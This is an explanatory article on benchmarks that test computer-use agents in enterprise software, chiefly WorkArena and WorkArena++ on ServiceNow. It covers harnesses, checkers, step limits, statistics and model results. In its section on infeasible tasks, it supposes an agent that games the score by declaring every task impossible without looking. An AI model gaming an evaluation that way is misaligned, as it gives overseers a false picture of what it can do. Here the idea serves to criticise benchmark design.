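# Benchmarks for Computer-Use Agents in Enterprise Software: WorkArena, Spider2-V and Later Tests of Professional Work

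## Agents, workplace software and what a benchmark score is

An enterprise agent benchmark is a test in which an AI program is given a job in the software that organisations use for work, and a second program (sometimes a judge) decides whether the job was done. The AI program is an agent, which is a language model (a system like GPT or Claude that reads and writes text) running in a loop in which it observes a situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Many of these agents use the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does, and are called computer-use agents. One that works only in a browser is a web agent.

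Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern. WorkArena uses ServiceNow, a platform on which companies handle IT requests and much of their other internal business. Spider2-V uses the tools of data engineers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the agent completed. It is easy to misread because it depends on choices the testers made beforehand, such as what the agent can see and how many actions it can take.

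### The agent loop

An agent might be asked to raise the priority of a support ticket, an IT department's record of a reported problem, from "moderate" to "critical". The harness, which is the code around the model, opens the ticket system in a browser and sends the model the instruction and a picture of the page. The model answers with an action, such as a click on the search box. The harness performs the click and sends back a new picture. The cycle repeats as the model types the ticket number, presses Enter, opens the record and picks "critical" from the priority menu.

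At this point the screen looks right, but nothing reaches the database until somebody presses Save, so an agent that stops here fails. A better one saves, looks at the page again and sends the action that means "finished".

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$. The agent gets an observation $o_t$ and issues an action $a_t$, and a transition function $T(s_t, a_t) = s_{t+1}$ gives the next state, which produces the next observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A reward function then scores the outcome 0 for failure, 1 for success and occasionally a fraction for partial completion.

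The important term is "partially observable". The state is everything in the software, including the database record behind a ticket form, but the agent observes only one screenful at a time. *WorkArena* (Drouin, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrowserGym, a browser environment that gives the agent only the current view and leaves it to keep any notes. Xie and colleagues gave their agents the three most recent observations and actions. An agent that reads a customer number on one page and needs it six pages later may have lost it.

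### What the agent receives and what it can do

A screenshot is the observation closest to what a person sees. Page code, the HTML from which the browser builds the page, is complete but very long. Drouin and colleagues measured ServiceNow pages at 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), even after removing scripts and styling.

The accessibility tree is a text outline that gives the role and text of each element on the screen. Software makers originally provided it for screen readers. In a sample from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the admin page of an online shop becomes a list of numbered entries, such as a link "SALES" and a button "Reload Data". Xie and colleagues found that a raw desktop tree ran to millions of tokens, so they filtered out some elements and kept only the tag, name, text, position and size of the rest. Some software leaves the text out. For example,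 Microsoft's Office for the web, the setting of Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), draws much of its interface on a canvas, so a program can't read the spreadsheet grid from the page source.

Numbered marks are a compromise in which the harness draws a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and the model gives an element's number instead of working out its position. The idea goes back to *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023).

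These choices used to affect some models' scores much more than others'. On OSWorld in 2024, GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also had the accessibility tree. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 5.40% to 5.10% with the same addition. A 2024 score therefore reflects both the model and its form of observation.

Agents can also act in different ways. An agent can click by coordinates, such as 300 pixels across and 540 down, which works on anything visible but requires good aim. It can also click by element. In WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, the command "click" with the number 1582 presses the "Add to Cart" button that carries that number. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, point out that this lets the agent pick from a list instead of aiming. This method doesn't work for targets that aren't on the list, such as a point on a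 drawing. Finally, an agent can write code, which lets it repeat an operation two hundred times in a single action.

Code can also bypass the screen. A terminal agent writes commands that call the software's programming interface directly, while a tool-use agent chooses from a fixed list of ready-made functions such as "create record". In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) found that the choice between using the screen, writing commands and calling ready-made functions changed both cost and success rate on three business platforms.

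### How enterprise software differs from a shopping site

Enterprise software includes tools for IT ticketing, customer records, accounting and data pipelines. ServiceNow alone had more than 7,000 corporate customers in 2023, including 85% of the Fortune 500. Drouin and colleagues write that such software often puts functionality ahead of ease of use, so workers take a long time to learn it. Online shops need to be easier to use because confused visitors leave, whereas employees have to learn the software they are given.

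A form task in WorkArena can involve as many as 26 fields. Some are behind tabs that the agent must open first, some auto-complete as the user types, and dates need a pop-up calendar. Forms can also change while the agent fills them in. For example, setting an incident's status to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field compulsory, so a plan made from one screenshot can be out of date after a single click. On some pages, right-clicking opens a special menu in certain areas but not others, and nothing on the screen shows which areas have one.

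Two employees who open the same page may see different records and buttons because their accounts have different permissions. WebArena simulates this by giving each site user profiles with their own roles and histories. In Spider2-V, 170 of the 494 tasks, about a third, require a real account with a vendor such as Snowflake, a cloud database company. ServiceNow lets support staff log in as another employee to diagnose a problem, and one WorkArena task is to use this function.

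### The parts of a benchmark

BrowserGym defines a new benchmark task with four functions named setup, teardown, validate and cheat, which roughly cover what any such test needs.

Setup and teardown control the environment, the running copy of the software in which the agent acts. Every attempt has to begin from the same state, or changes left by one agent could affect the next agent's result. OSWorld uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can return to a saved snapshot. The setup script then downloads files and opens programs, often so that the agent starts partway through someone's work. Cloud software is harder to reset because its data sits on the vendor's servers, where a local snapshot can't restore it. *Spider2-V* (Cao, Lei and colleagues) uses scripts that call each service's programming interface to reset the online workspace before a run.

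A task is a type of job, and an instance is that job with particular names and values filled in. WebArena has 812 instances made from 241 templates, such as "create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one", in which both site names can be replaced. WorkArena has 19,912 instances of 33 tasks. The number of tasks is the measure of a test's variety, even though the number of instances is more impressive.

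BrowserGym calls its oracle solution a "cheat". This is a hand-written script that completes the task, which proves that the task is possible. When a software update breaks the script, the maintainers also know which task to repair. Xie and colleagues had no such scripts, and instead asked two people who hadn't written a task to attempt it by hand.

Validate is the checker, which decides whether the agent completed the task. Earlier tests often compared an agent's clicks with a recorded sequence, so an agent that reached the same result by a different route could fail. WebArena and its successors check the outcome instead. Spider2-V's checkers compare a file with a reference copy, read a setting from the software (such as the schedule of a data transfer), or run what the agent built to see if it works. Artificial Analysis gives a spreadsheet example in which the agent must fill in a missing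 total in cell C5. The agent clicks the cell, types 200, presses Enter and finishes. The checker then opens the saved file to confirm that C5 contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed. In OSWorld, 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and the agent passes those by declaring them infeasible.

Benchmarks also cap the number of steps an agent can take, mainly to limit what testers spend on agents that get lost. WorkArena and OSWorld both started with a cap of 15. The cap can have a large effect on scores. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results on a cleaned-up version of OSWorld, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100 on the same set of tasks.

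For OSWorld's human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students with basic software skills who had not used the programs or seen the tasks. The students got 72.36% of the tasks right, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The same researchers tested people on 100 WebArena tasks in the same way and measured 88%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported 78.24% on their own sample. The difference of roughly ten points apparently depends on who is tested and which tasks they get. An agent that beats such a baseline has done better than newcomers, but people who use the software every day would presumably score a good deal higher.

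### Success rate and standard error

The success rate $p$ is the number of runs that the checker accepts as complete, divided by the number of runs $n$. Its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's instances as a random sample from a very large pool of instances it could have included. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score.

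Bechard and colleagues ran their agents on 330 ServiceNow instances, and several landed near 78%. For that score $p(1-p) = 0.78 \times 0.22 = 0.1716$. Dividing by 330 gives 0.00052, whose square root is 0.0228, or about 2.3 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 73.5% to 82.5%. Now take two of their results with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6: 77.6% for the agent working through the browser and 79.1% for the one working through a terminal. The standard error of the difference, if one treats the two scores as independent, is about 3.2 points, and the gap is 1.5. Nobody should rank the two on that evidence. (Both agents faced the same instances, so an instance-by-instance comparison would be sharper, as Miller recommends.)

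The same arithmetic explains how Claude Sonnet 4 could score 43.9% on the OSWorld leaderboard with 50 steps but 41.4% with 100. The extra steps probably did no harm, because the 2.5-point gap is smaller than one standard error, which is about 2.6 points at that level with 369 tasks.

The formula assumes that instances are independent, but ten instances of one task are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because an agent that can't operate a certain menu will fail every instance that needs it. Miller shows how much this can matter on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the standard error was 0.44 by the simple method and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping. The 330 ServiceNow instances build on WorkArena's tasks, and their number matches 33 tasks with ten instances each. In the worst case, where an agent passes or fails all ten instances of a task together,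 there are only 33 independent observations and the standard error is 7.2 points instead of 2.3.

That worst case applies when estimating how the agent would do on other ServiceNow tasks. The error is smaller when estimating its success rate on only these 33. Drouin and colleagues used stratified resampling of their runs and reported an error of 1.5 points for a success rate of 42.7%, while the simple formula gives 2.7 points.

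All of these figures measure only chance variation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a score as the output of a pipeline in which a task may be out of date or a checker may reject a valid solution. Standard errors don't reflect either fault, and adding more instances of the same kind doesn't help.

### From toy pages to workplace software

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work with a platform where agents did web tasks using raw keyboard and mouse actions. Its best-known offshoot, MiniWoB, consisted of toy web pages 160 pixels wide and 210 high. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended MiniWoB and presented a system that learned each task by trial and error from a few human demonstrations. The system's success rate was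 100% on ticking up to six specified checkboxes and 0% on acting on every matching tweet in a mock feed.

In 2023, WebArena replaced toy environments with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. OSWorld extended testing to the whole desktop in April 2024, and the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks. WorkArena and Spider2-V, also from 2024, applied the method to enterprise software.

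The older tests have since become much easier for new models. Yutori reported that by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on the cleaned-up OSWorld without using the accessibility tree. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 office tasks in the browser, using only screenshots. That figure averages partial marks, so it is not strictly a success rate. Artificial Analysis also judged other public browser benchmarks to be close to saturation for the leading models. The first published scores on WorkArena and Spider2-V came from the generation of models that scored 12% on OSWorld.

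## Single operations in one business platform: WorkArena on ServiceNow

An atomic task consists of one kind of operation in the software, such as filtering a list or filling in a form, and all of WorkArena's original tasks are atomic. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an IT support worker who sets up new employees. The worker opens a list of requests from the menu, filters it to find their own requests, sorts those by priority, fills in a form to create each new user and orders each of them a laptop from an internal catalogue. WorkArena covers all of these operations but tests each separately, so an agent passes a filtering task, and the run ends, once it has filtered the list correctly.

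Testing operations separately makes weaknesses easy to find. If an agent fails a whole onboarding job, it can be hard to tell which step went wrong, but an agent that passes most ordering tasks and fails every filtering task has an obvious problem with filters. Later papers call these single-operation tasks "WorkArena-L1", for level 1, to distinguish them from the longer ones in WorkArena++.

### How WorkArena builds a task

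WorkArena generates each instruction from a goal template, and the instruction contains every value the agent will need. For example, an instruction to create a hardware asset, which is a record of a piece of equipment the company owns, might list a serial number, model, department and purchase date, each next to its field name. The agent has to enter them all in the form.

The setup function logs in, adds any records the task needs and opens the starting page. The harness then posts the instruction in a chat window, and the agent fills in the form, which has tabs, auto-completing fields and a pop-up calendar. After the agent submits the form, the checker queries ServiceNow's database for records the agent created and compares their values with the instruction. During the run, the checker can also return error messages, for example when a required field is empty or wrong data has reached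 the database. The teardown function then removes whatever the run created.

The oracle solution for this task is a script written with Playwright, Microsoft's library for controlling a browser from code. It takes 47 actions on average. The script can also serve as a demonstration for agents to learn from.

For a catalogue order, the checker checks the database for the right items, quantities and options. For a filtered or sorted list, it inspects the page. For menu tasks, it confirms that the agent reached the right page or logged in as the right user.

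The knowledge base task, in which the agent searches a company's internal articles to answer a question, took the most preparation. Drouin and colleagues started from 100 invented facts, such as the password to a conference room, and had GPT-4 write an article around each one. GPT-4 then worded each question ten ways. The researchers tested each wording by giving GPT-3.5 the article and asking it to answer, and GPT-4 rewrote any wording that GPT-3.5 got wrong. The checker accepts a set of equivalent answers, so "85%" passes when the article gives "8.5/10".

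### The 33 tasks

The tasks fall into the groups below. The third column gives the average number of actions per task in the oracle solution, and the last gives GPT-4's success rate in the preprint, which did not yet include dashboards. All figures come from Drouin and colleagues.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Instances | Actions in the script | GPT-4 in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list | 6 | 6,000 | 12.7 to 19.9 | 0% |
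| Sort a list | 6 | 900 | 7.4 to 8.3 | 58.3% |
| Fill in a form | 5 | 5,000 | 10 to 47.1 | 58.0% |
| Search the knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Order from the catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | 4 to 9 | 78.9% |
| Read a chart on a dashboard | 4 | 1,862 | 1 to 2 | – |
| Use a menu or log in as another user | 2 | 1,600 | 3 to 7 | 95.0% |
| **Total** | **33** | **19,912** | | **54.8%** |

The number of instances is partly arbitrary. Lists and forms allow so many combinations of values that Drouin and colleagues capped each of those tasks at 1,000 instances or fewer. The preprint had 29 tasks and 23,150 instances. The later version has four more tasks but fewer instances, because each sorting task now has 150 instances instead of 1,000.

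This hardly affects the scores, because testers usually run ten instances of each task, for the 330 runs behind most published results. Every task therefore counts equally, so the nine ordering tasks make up 27% of the score and the one knowledge base task makes up 3%, although searching for information is surely a larger part of office work than ordering equipment.

Many of the 33 tasks are also very similar. The six filtering tasks apply the same operation to six tables, such as users, incidents and hardware, and the ordering tasks differ mainly in the product and its options. An agent that learns how ServiceNow's filter works can probably pass all six filtering tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes the related criticism that WorkArena's instances vary in only one way, such as the form or question used, and that the page layout and system state don't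 vary independently.

### ServiceNow's pages and BrowserGym

ServiceNow's pages are hard for a program to read because of features in their code that users don't see. Many contain nested frames, which are separate pages displayed inside the main one, so a menu and the form next to it can belong to different documents. Others use a "shadow DOM", which hides part of a page from an ordinary search of its code. ServiceNow also has its own HTML tags, which a model is unlikely to have seen on other websites.

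The length of the page code was also a problem, because the computation needed to process text grows with the square of its length. A model reading a page of 100,000 tokens computes 10 billion attention values (measures of how much one token affects the processing of another) in each of its layers. In the preprint, GPT-4 received at most 40,000 tokens and GPT-3.5 at most 15,000. When a page didn't fit, the harness cut the page code and the accessibility tree until it did. If this removed a button the agent needed, the agent had no way to know the button existed.

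BrowserGym deals with some of this by giving every element on the page, including those inside nested frames, a unique identifier and recording its position and whether it is visible. The harness can then leave out elements a person wouldn't see. At each step, BrowserGym provides the agent with the chat messages, the addresses of the open pages, any error from the last action, the page code, the accessibility tree and a screenshot. The agent's designer decides which of these to pass to the model.

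The agent's designer also chooses which actions it can take. Most WorkArena agents click elements by identifier rather than by coordinates. In the preprint, adding coordinates helped GPT-4 on MiniWoB, an older set of toy web pages, where some tasks require a click at a particular point in a drawing. Coordinates didn't help on WorkArena because identifiers are enough for every task. A typical WorkArena score comes from an agent that reads a text outline of the page and names the element to act on, so it doesn't show whether the same model could find and click the right spot on a screen.

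A new benchmark needs only four functions, so other tests were easy to add to the same environment. Drouin and colleagues converted MiniWoB themselves, and *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* extended the collection so that researchers could compare agents under the same conditions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) used the environment to test its agents on five benchmarks. This shared environment may be a more lasting contribution than the 33 tasks.

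### The results in 2024

With a limit of 15 steps, GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the runs, Llama 3 completed 17.9% and GPT-3.5 completed 6.1%. GPT-4o succeeded on 77.8% of catalogue orders but on none of the list filters. Each task was run ten times, so GPT-4o had about 141 successes in 330 runs, and 70 of them were catalogue orders. On the other tasks, it completed about 30% of its runs.

To filter a list in ServiceNow, the agent has to open a hidden panel, add a row for each condition (up to five), fill in each row and press "Run". A mistake in any row gives the wrong list.

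The GPT-4 agent in the preprint scored 54.8%, higher than the newer GPT-4o agent in the later version. This doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse, because between the two versions Drouin and colleagues added the dashboard tasks, raised the limit from 10 steps to 15 and revised the agent.

The preprint also includes an ablation, an experiment that changes an agent's features one at a time to see which matter. The basic GPT-4 agent, which reasoned step by step before each action, scored 50.7%. Showing it the error message from its last failed action raised this to 54.8%. Letting it send several actions at once gave 50.2%, and the four other features, all extra information or extra ways of clicking, gave between 50% and 52%. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of these differences are probably chance. Drouin and colleagues suspect that the extra features distracted the model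 by lengthening an already long prompt. Screenshots gave GPT-4 only a marginal improvement on MiniWoB.

The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 36 points in the preprint, and CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, failed every run. CodeLlama often copied the example actions from its instructions, even when they did not fit the current page.

### Newer models and the step limit

In August 2025, jaiswala submitted scores for several newer models to the benchmark's public leaderboard in *new-results*. GPT-5 completed 79.1% of the runs, Claude 4 Sonnet 63.3%, GPT-5-mini 60.6% and GPT-5-nano 40.6%. According to a note on the GPT-5 entry, its evaluation did not follow the standard protocol because the limit was 30 steps instead of 15.

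Another set of results suggests how much those extra steps helped. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal et al., 2025) tested the same three OpenAI models on the same tasks. Its plain agent scored 41% with GPT-5-nano and 61% with GPT-5-mini, almost exactly matching the leaderboard, but its 66.1% with GPT-5 was 13 points below the leaderboard. GPT-5 is also the only one of the three whose leaderboard run had the higher step limit. The agents may have differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that GPT-5 often ran out of steps when it had only 15.

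The oracle solutions also suggest that the step limit was too low for some tasks. In 9 of the 33 tasks, including five of the six filtering tasks, the script needs more than 15 actions on average. An agent that followed the script at one action per step would run out of steps on most instances of these tasks. The scripts do seem to be longer than necessary, since GPT-4 completed 58% of the form tasks in the preprint with a limit of only 10 steps. The limit also can't fully explain the zero on filtering in 2024, because GPT-4o failed to filter the user list too, and the script for that task averages 12.7 actions. Still, the limit was meant to save money on agents that were getting lost, and it had begun to penalise some that were on the right track.

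By April 2026, the best score Lù and Reddy had measured was 79.7%, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheaper model, scored 58.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 57.0%. Bechard and colleagues ran web agents built on other 2026 models on an adapted version of the tasks with new checkers, and these scored between 62.1% and 77.6%. Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro have scored 98% on Artificial Analysis's browser office tasks, and they would presumably score above 80% on WorkArena too.

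WorkArena also no longer looks harder than MiniWoB. In the preprint, GPT-4 scored 71.7% on MiniWoB and 54.8% on WorkArena, which Drouin and colleagues took as a sign of how much more difficult real enterprise software was. On the 2025 leaderboard, GPT-5 has 71.5% on MiniWoB and 79.1% on WorkArena. GPT-5 is probably better than GPT-4 at toy web pages, but its MiniWoB score may be low because the leaderboard's agent, which received no screenshots and clicked only by identifier, couldn't do some of the tasks that depend on position.

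### Interface skill and competence at work

The instructions contain every value, so an agent can pass all 33 tasks without making decisions about the work itself, such as which requests are urgent or which laptop a new salesperson should have. It only has to find the right controls and operate them correctly, and several results suggest that most failures happen in these steps.

Drouin and colleagues screened the questions for WorkArena's knowledge base task with GPT-3.5 to check that it could answer them when given the right article. In the preprint's results, GPT-3.5 scored 0% on the task itself, which added only the work of searching for the article in a browser and submitting the answer.

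Nekoei and colleagues gave agents short hints about the interface that contained no knowledge about IT support. A language model wrote the hints after reading records of earlier runs, including failed ones, on other instances of the same tasks. The hints raised GPT-5's score from 66.1% to 77.0%. One hint tells the agent to use the "All" menu, type the application's name into the correct filter box and wait for the menu to load. Without this hint, agents often typed into the wrong search box or clicked before the menu had opened.

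The quality of the hint matters too. When one version of the system produced hints that directed the agent to the column headers and the "Personalize List" menu, the agent sorted the hardware list correctly in 10% of runs. A better version produced hints that listed the steps: open the filter panel, click "Add Sort", choose the fields in order and run the filter. With these hints, the same model succeeded in 70% of runs. ServiceNow's documentation was less useful, adding only three points for each of the two smaller models.

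Some of the skill is general, however. Lù and Reddy trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 2,322 successful runs by Gemini 3 Pro on six websites, including a forum, a shop and a code-hosting site but not ServiceNow. The small model's WorkArena score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%. The skills of filling in fields, reading tables and navigating menus evidently carry over between sites, even when the pages look quite different.

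An 80% score on WorkArena is therefore good evidence that an agent can operate ServiceNow when somebody tells it exactly what to enter. This is useful because much office work consists of copying values from an email into a form, and an agent that can't do this reliably is no use for anything more ambitious. The hints also suggest that a company could remove many of the remaining errors by writing a page of notes for each common operation. The score is poor evidence about jobs where the agent has to work out what to enter. In Lù and Reddy's tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.7% on these tasks but 41.6% on a set of longer ones from WorkArena++.

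### The vendor's role

ServiceNow's researchers built this test on the company's own product. The results don't fit very well with the worry that a company selling workplace automation would design a test that its software passes, or that makes automation seem close. In the company's announcement, *Introducing WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues called the best agent slow and expensive, said that agents were "not quite ready to substitute humans", and compared the marketing around them to the emperor's new clothes.

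The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. According to the same announcement, the tasks came from what new ServiceNow employees do during onboarding. They represent the everyday use of one product as its maker sees it. ServiceNow is common enough that this is a sensible place to start, but the software used in a hospital or an accounting firm could pose quite different problems, which WorkArena does not measure.

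In the preprint, Drouin and colleagues chose their agent's settings using three of the ten instances of each task and calculated its score on the other seven. Both sets of instances came from the same tasks, so the settings suited the test to some degree. The effect can't have been large for GPT-4, because the seven configurations they tried scored between 50.2% and 54.8%. Picking the best one could have added a few points at most, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was many times that. Entries on the public leaderboard now state whether an agent was tuned on the benchmark and whether it followed the protocol, and these disclosures show that GPT-5 had 30 steps.

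Training is a bigger risk than tuning. The tasks are public, and researchers do train on them. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes an experiment that used 24 WorkArena tasks for training and 7 others for testing. Even with separate test tasks, a model trained on some of the 33 will have practised much of what the others need, because so many are variations on one another. A high score is therefore somewhat suspect when the model's training history is unknown.

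One of WorkArena's strengths is that anyone can read its code, goals, scripts and checkers. Running it has become a little more complicated. The paper describes free developer instances, small copies of ServiceNow that anybody could sign up for. Under the current instructions in ServiceNow's *WorkArena benchmark for BrowserGym*, testers fill in a form on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and wait for approval. ServiceNow's terms for those instances allow benchmarking and research but forbid training.

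Outside testers still depend on ServiceNow's servers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* credits WorkArena with using the real, unmodified platform and checking results by program, but objects that testers can't save a snapshot of the system and return to it exactly. ServiceNow also updates its product. The oracle scripts catch updates that break a task, but an update that only moves a menu or renames a button could make the test slightly easier or harder. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore come from somewhat different pages, even when the instructions are identical.

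## Workflows whose steps the agent must work out: WorkArena++

A compositional task chains several atomic tasks into a workflow, such as setting up a new employee. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) tests whole workflows, so an agent that creates the employee's account and orders the laptop but skips the form that assigns the laptop fails the task.

Workflows are harder than single operations because they have more steps, any of which can go wrong, and because employees usually aren't given a list of the steps. An employee gets a ticket and has to know the company's procedure or look it up. To separate these two difficulties, Boisvert and colleagues wrote 341 workflows and posed each one at two levels, for a total of 682 tasks. At level 2, a chat message lists the steps. At level 3, the agent gets a ticket with the details of the job and has to find the procedure in the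 company's knowledge base. Since the workflow is the same at both levels, the difference in scores should show how much harder a job becomes when the agent has to find the steps itself.

### Deleting duplicate expenses at both levels

One workflow is to remove duplicate entries from a list of expenses. In the easiest version at level 2, the agent receives a chat message with three instructions: open the "Expense Lines" page of the "Cost" application, filter the list for descriptions containing a tag such as "#SERIES-0cbf9a92-4", and delete lines with the same description until one remains. The message doesn't include steps for using the menu or building the filter.

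At level 3, the chat message only asks the agent to complete the task, and the browser shows a ticket that refers to a knowledge base article on managing expenses. The article gives these rules for each set of duplicates:

1. Keep the lines linked to a piece of work, such as an incident, and delete the others.
2. If all of them or none of them have such a link, keep the oldest.
3. If they have the same date, keep the most expensive.
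4. If they also cost the same, keep any one.

Suppose two lines both have the description "Server repair". One is for $900 in March with no link, and the other is for $400 in May with a link to an incident. The agent should delete the March line, even though it is older and more expensive. If neither had a link, it should delete the May line instead.

The agent also has to write the rules into its reasoning to still have them when it reaches the expense list, because the harness sends back the model's earlier reasoning and actions but not the earlier pages. After deleting the right lines, it must go back to the ticket, set its state to "Closed Complete" and press "Update". Level 3 therefore adds steps as well as leaving the steps unstated, so comparing the levels doesn't completely separate the effects of these two changes.

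### The five groups of skills

Boisvert and colleagues group the workflows by the main skill each requires. Their standard test draws 235 instances at each level and distributes them across these groups more evenly than the workflows are distributed.

| Skill | Workflows | Instances in the test, per level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and problem solving | 66 | 44 | Schedule IT changes so that they don't overlap |
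| Information retrieval | 39 | 56 | Find the item lowest in stock on a chart and reorder it |
| Data-driven decisions | 156 | 55 | Choose the best investments within a budget |
| Memorization | 28 | 48 | Set up a new employee from a long list of details |
| Infeasible tasks | 52 | 32 | Recognise that a form lacks the requested field |
| **Total** | **341** | **235** | |

Many of the workflows are variations on one another, as in the original WorkArena. For example, 48 of the 66 planning workflows are about scheduling changes to IT systems, and 116 of all 341 workflows start with reading a chart.

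The scheduling rules are fairly realistic. High-risk changes take three days, moderate-risk changes two and low-risk changes one. Changes with a higher impact come first, no two may overlap, and the gap between consecutive changes can't exceed a day, or an hour if the schedule is "tight". All the changes must fit within a given period. The agent also has to enter its dates as "planned" and leave the "actual" dates empty.

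In the investment task, each possible investment is a line in the expense list, with its cost in the amount field and its return in the description. The agent has to choose the set with the highest total return that fits the budget. This is a small case of the knapsack problem. If investment $i$ costs $c_i$ and returns $r_i$, and the budget is $B$, the problem is

$$\max \sum_i r_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B, \qquad x_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

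where $x_i$ is 1 if the agent chooses the investment and 0 if it doesn't. The obvious shortcut of taking the best return per dollar first can fail. Say the budget is $100,000. Investment A costs $60,000 and returns $90,000, B costs $50,000 and returns $70,000, and C costs $50,000 and returns $65,000. A has the best ratio, but buying it leaves too little for either of the others, whereas B and C together return $135,000. The agents in this test can't run code, so they have to compare the combinations in their written reasoning. Some versions ask only for the answer in the chat. Others require the agent to delete every investment it rejected, so an arithmetic mistake there removes the wrong records.

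### Tasks the agent should decline

An infeasible task asks for something impossible, such as filling in a field that the form doesn't have or ordering a product in a configuration that the catalogue doesn't offer. The agent should report that the task can't be done, using an action that Boisvert and colleagues added for this purpose. In half of the test's infeasible instances, it must also give the correct reason, for example by naming the missing field.

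Recognizing infeasible tasks matters at work, because an agent that always does something will eventually put data in the wrong place. But the score for this skill is hard to interpret alone. An agent that declared every task impossible without looking at a page would presumably pass the 16 infeasible instances that don't require it to give a reason. Those instances make up 6.8% of the level 2 test, so the agent would score more than twice what GPT-4o did on that test in 2024.

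Later results are similarly ambiguous. In the tests by Lù and Reddy, the open model Qwen3.5-27B passed 13 of 26 infeasible instances, as many as Gemini 3 Pro, although it scored less than half as high on the whole level 2 set. Qwen may be good at spotting impossible requests, or it may just give up more readily. To tell which, one would need to know how often each model declined tasks it could have done.

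Training on successful runs doesn't seem to teach a model to decline infeasible tasks. When Lù and Reddy trained the smaller Qwen3.5-9B on successful runs from other websites, its success rate on the level 2 filtering tasks rose from 2.4% to 33.3%, but its result on infeasible tasks fell from one success in 26 to none.

### Combined scripts and separate accounts

The oracle solution of a workflow runs the scripts of its atomic tasks one after another. For some workflows, such as setting up a new employee, the checker also validates each step in turn. For others, it queries the database once to check the final result. Building workflows from atomic tasks makes the benchmark easy to extend. For example, to add a step in which the agent creates the new employee's first assignment, a developer only needs to write a script and a checker for that step.

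The scripts can also record the page and action at every step, which produces thousands of worked examples for training models. Boisvert and colleagues reserve ten random seeds (the numbers that determine which instances the test draws) for evaluation. They ask developers to tune agents on other seeds or, preferably, on other benchmarks, but nothing enforces this.

Each task runs in a new user account, which the setup function creates and the teardown function deletes, so that one agent's changes to settings, such as hiding a column in a list, don't affect what the next agent sees. The tags in the descriptions presumably stop agents from working on each other's records. Each run also uses one of ten invented company brands, with its own colours and logo, to vary the look of the pages. This makes no difference to an agent that reads only the text outline of a page, as most of those tested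 so far do.

A script doesn't need to understand the ticket or the article, so it can't prove that the instructions are good enough for anyone to work out the steps. The benchmark's developers needed people to test that.

### The results in 2024

Fifteen volunteers attempted 98 instances, made up of 49 workflow instances at both levels. They watched a 15-minute video and spent another 15 minutes exploring ServiceNow, and each then attempted up to seven tasks. They solved 93.9% at each level. GPT-4o solved 2.1% of the same instances at level 2 and none at level 3. (The paper's text gives the 2.1% as an overall score, but its results table has it only for level 2.)

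The human score probably overstates human performance a little. Eleven of the fifteen participants had worked at ServiceNow, although some in research roles that didn't involve the product, and seven said they had never used it. They had no limit on their actions, and a button showed them whether the task was complete, so they could go back and look for a missed step. During the study, many participants changed a ticket's state but didn't save it, and the organisers told everyone that they had to press "Update". These factors explain only a small part of a gap of more than 90 points. People also did as well at level 3 as at level 2, which suggests that looking up the procedure added little difficulty for them.

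On the full test, with a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o solved 3.0% of instances at level 2 and 0% at level 3. Its seven successes at level 2 were all on memorization tasks, where the instructions are long but leave little to decide. Adding screenshots gave it two more successes, both on tasks that involved reading charts. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mixtral failed every instance at both levels.

### How the agents failed

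Boisvert and colleagues looked for errors in runs by GPT-4o and Llama 3. Some of the agents' actions referred to things that didn't exist. When GPT-4o couldn't find a menu, for instance, it might try to click "the button with the text All", although the harness accepts only identifiers from the page. It also sometimes called functions that the harness didn't offer.

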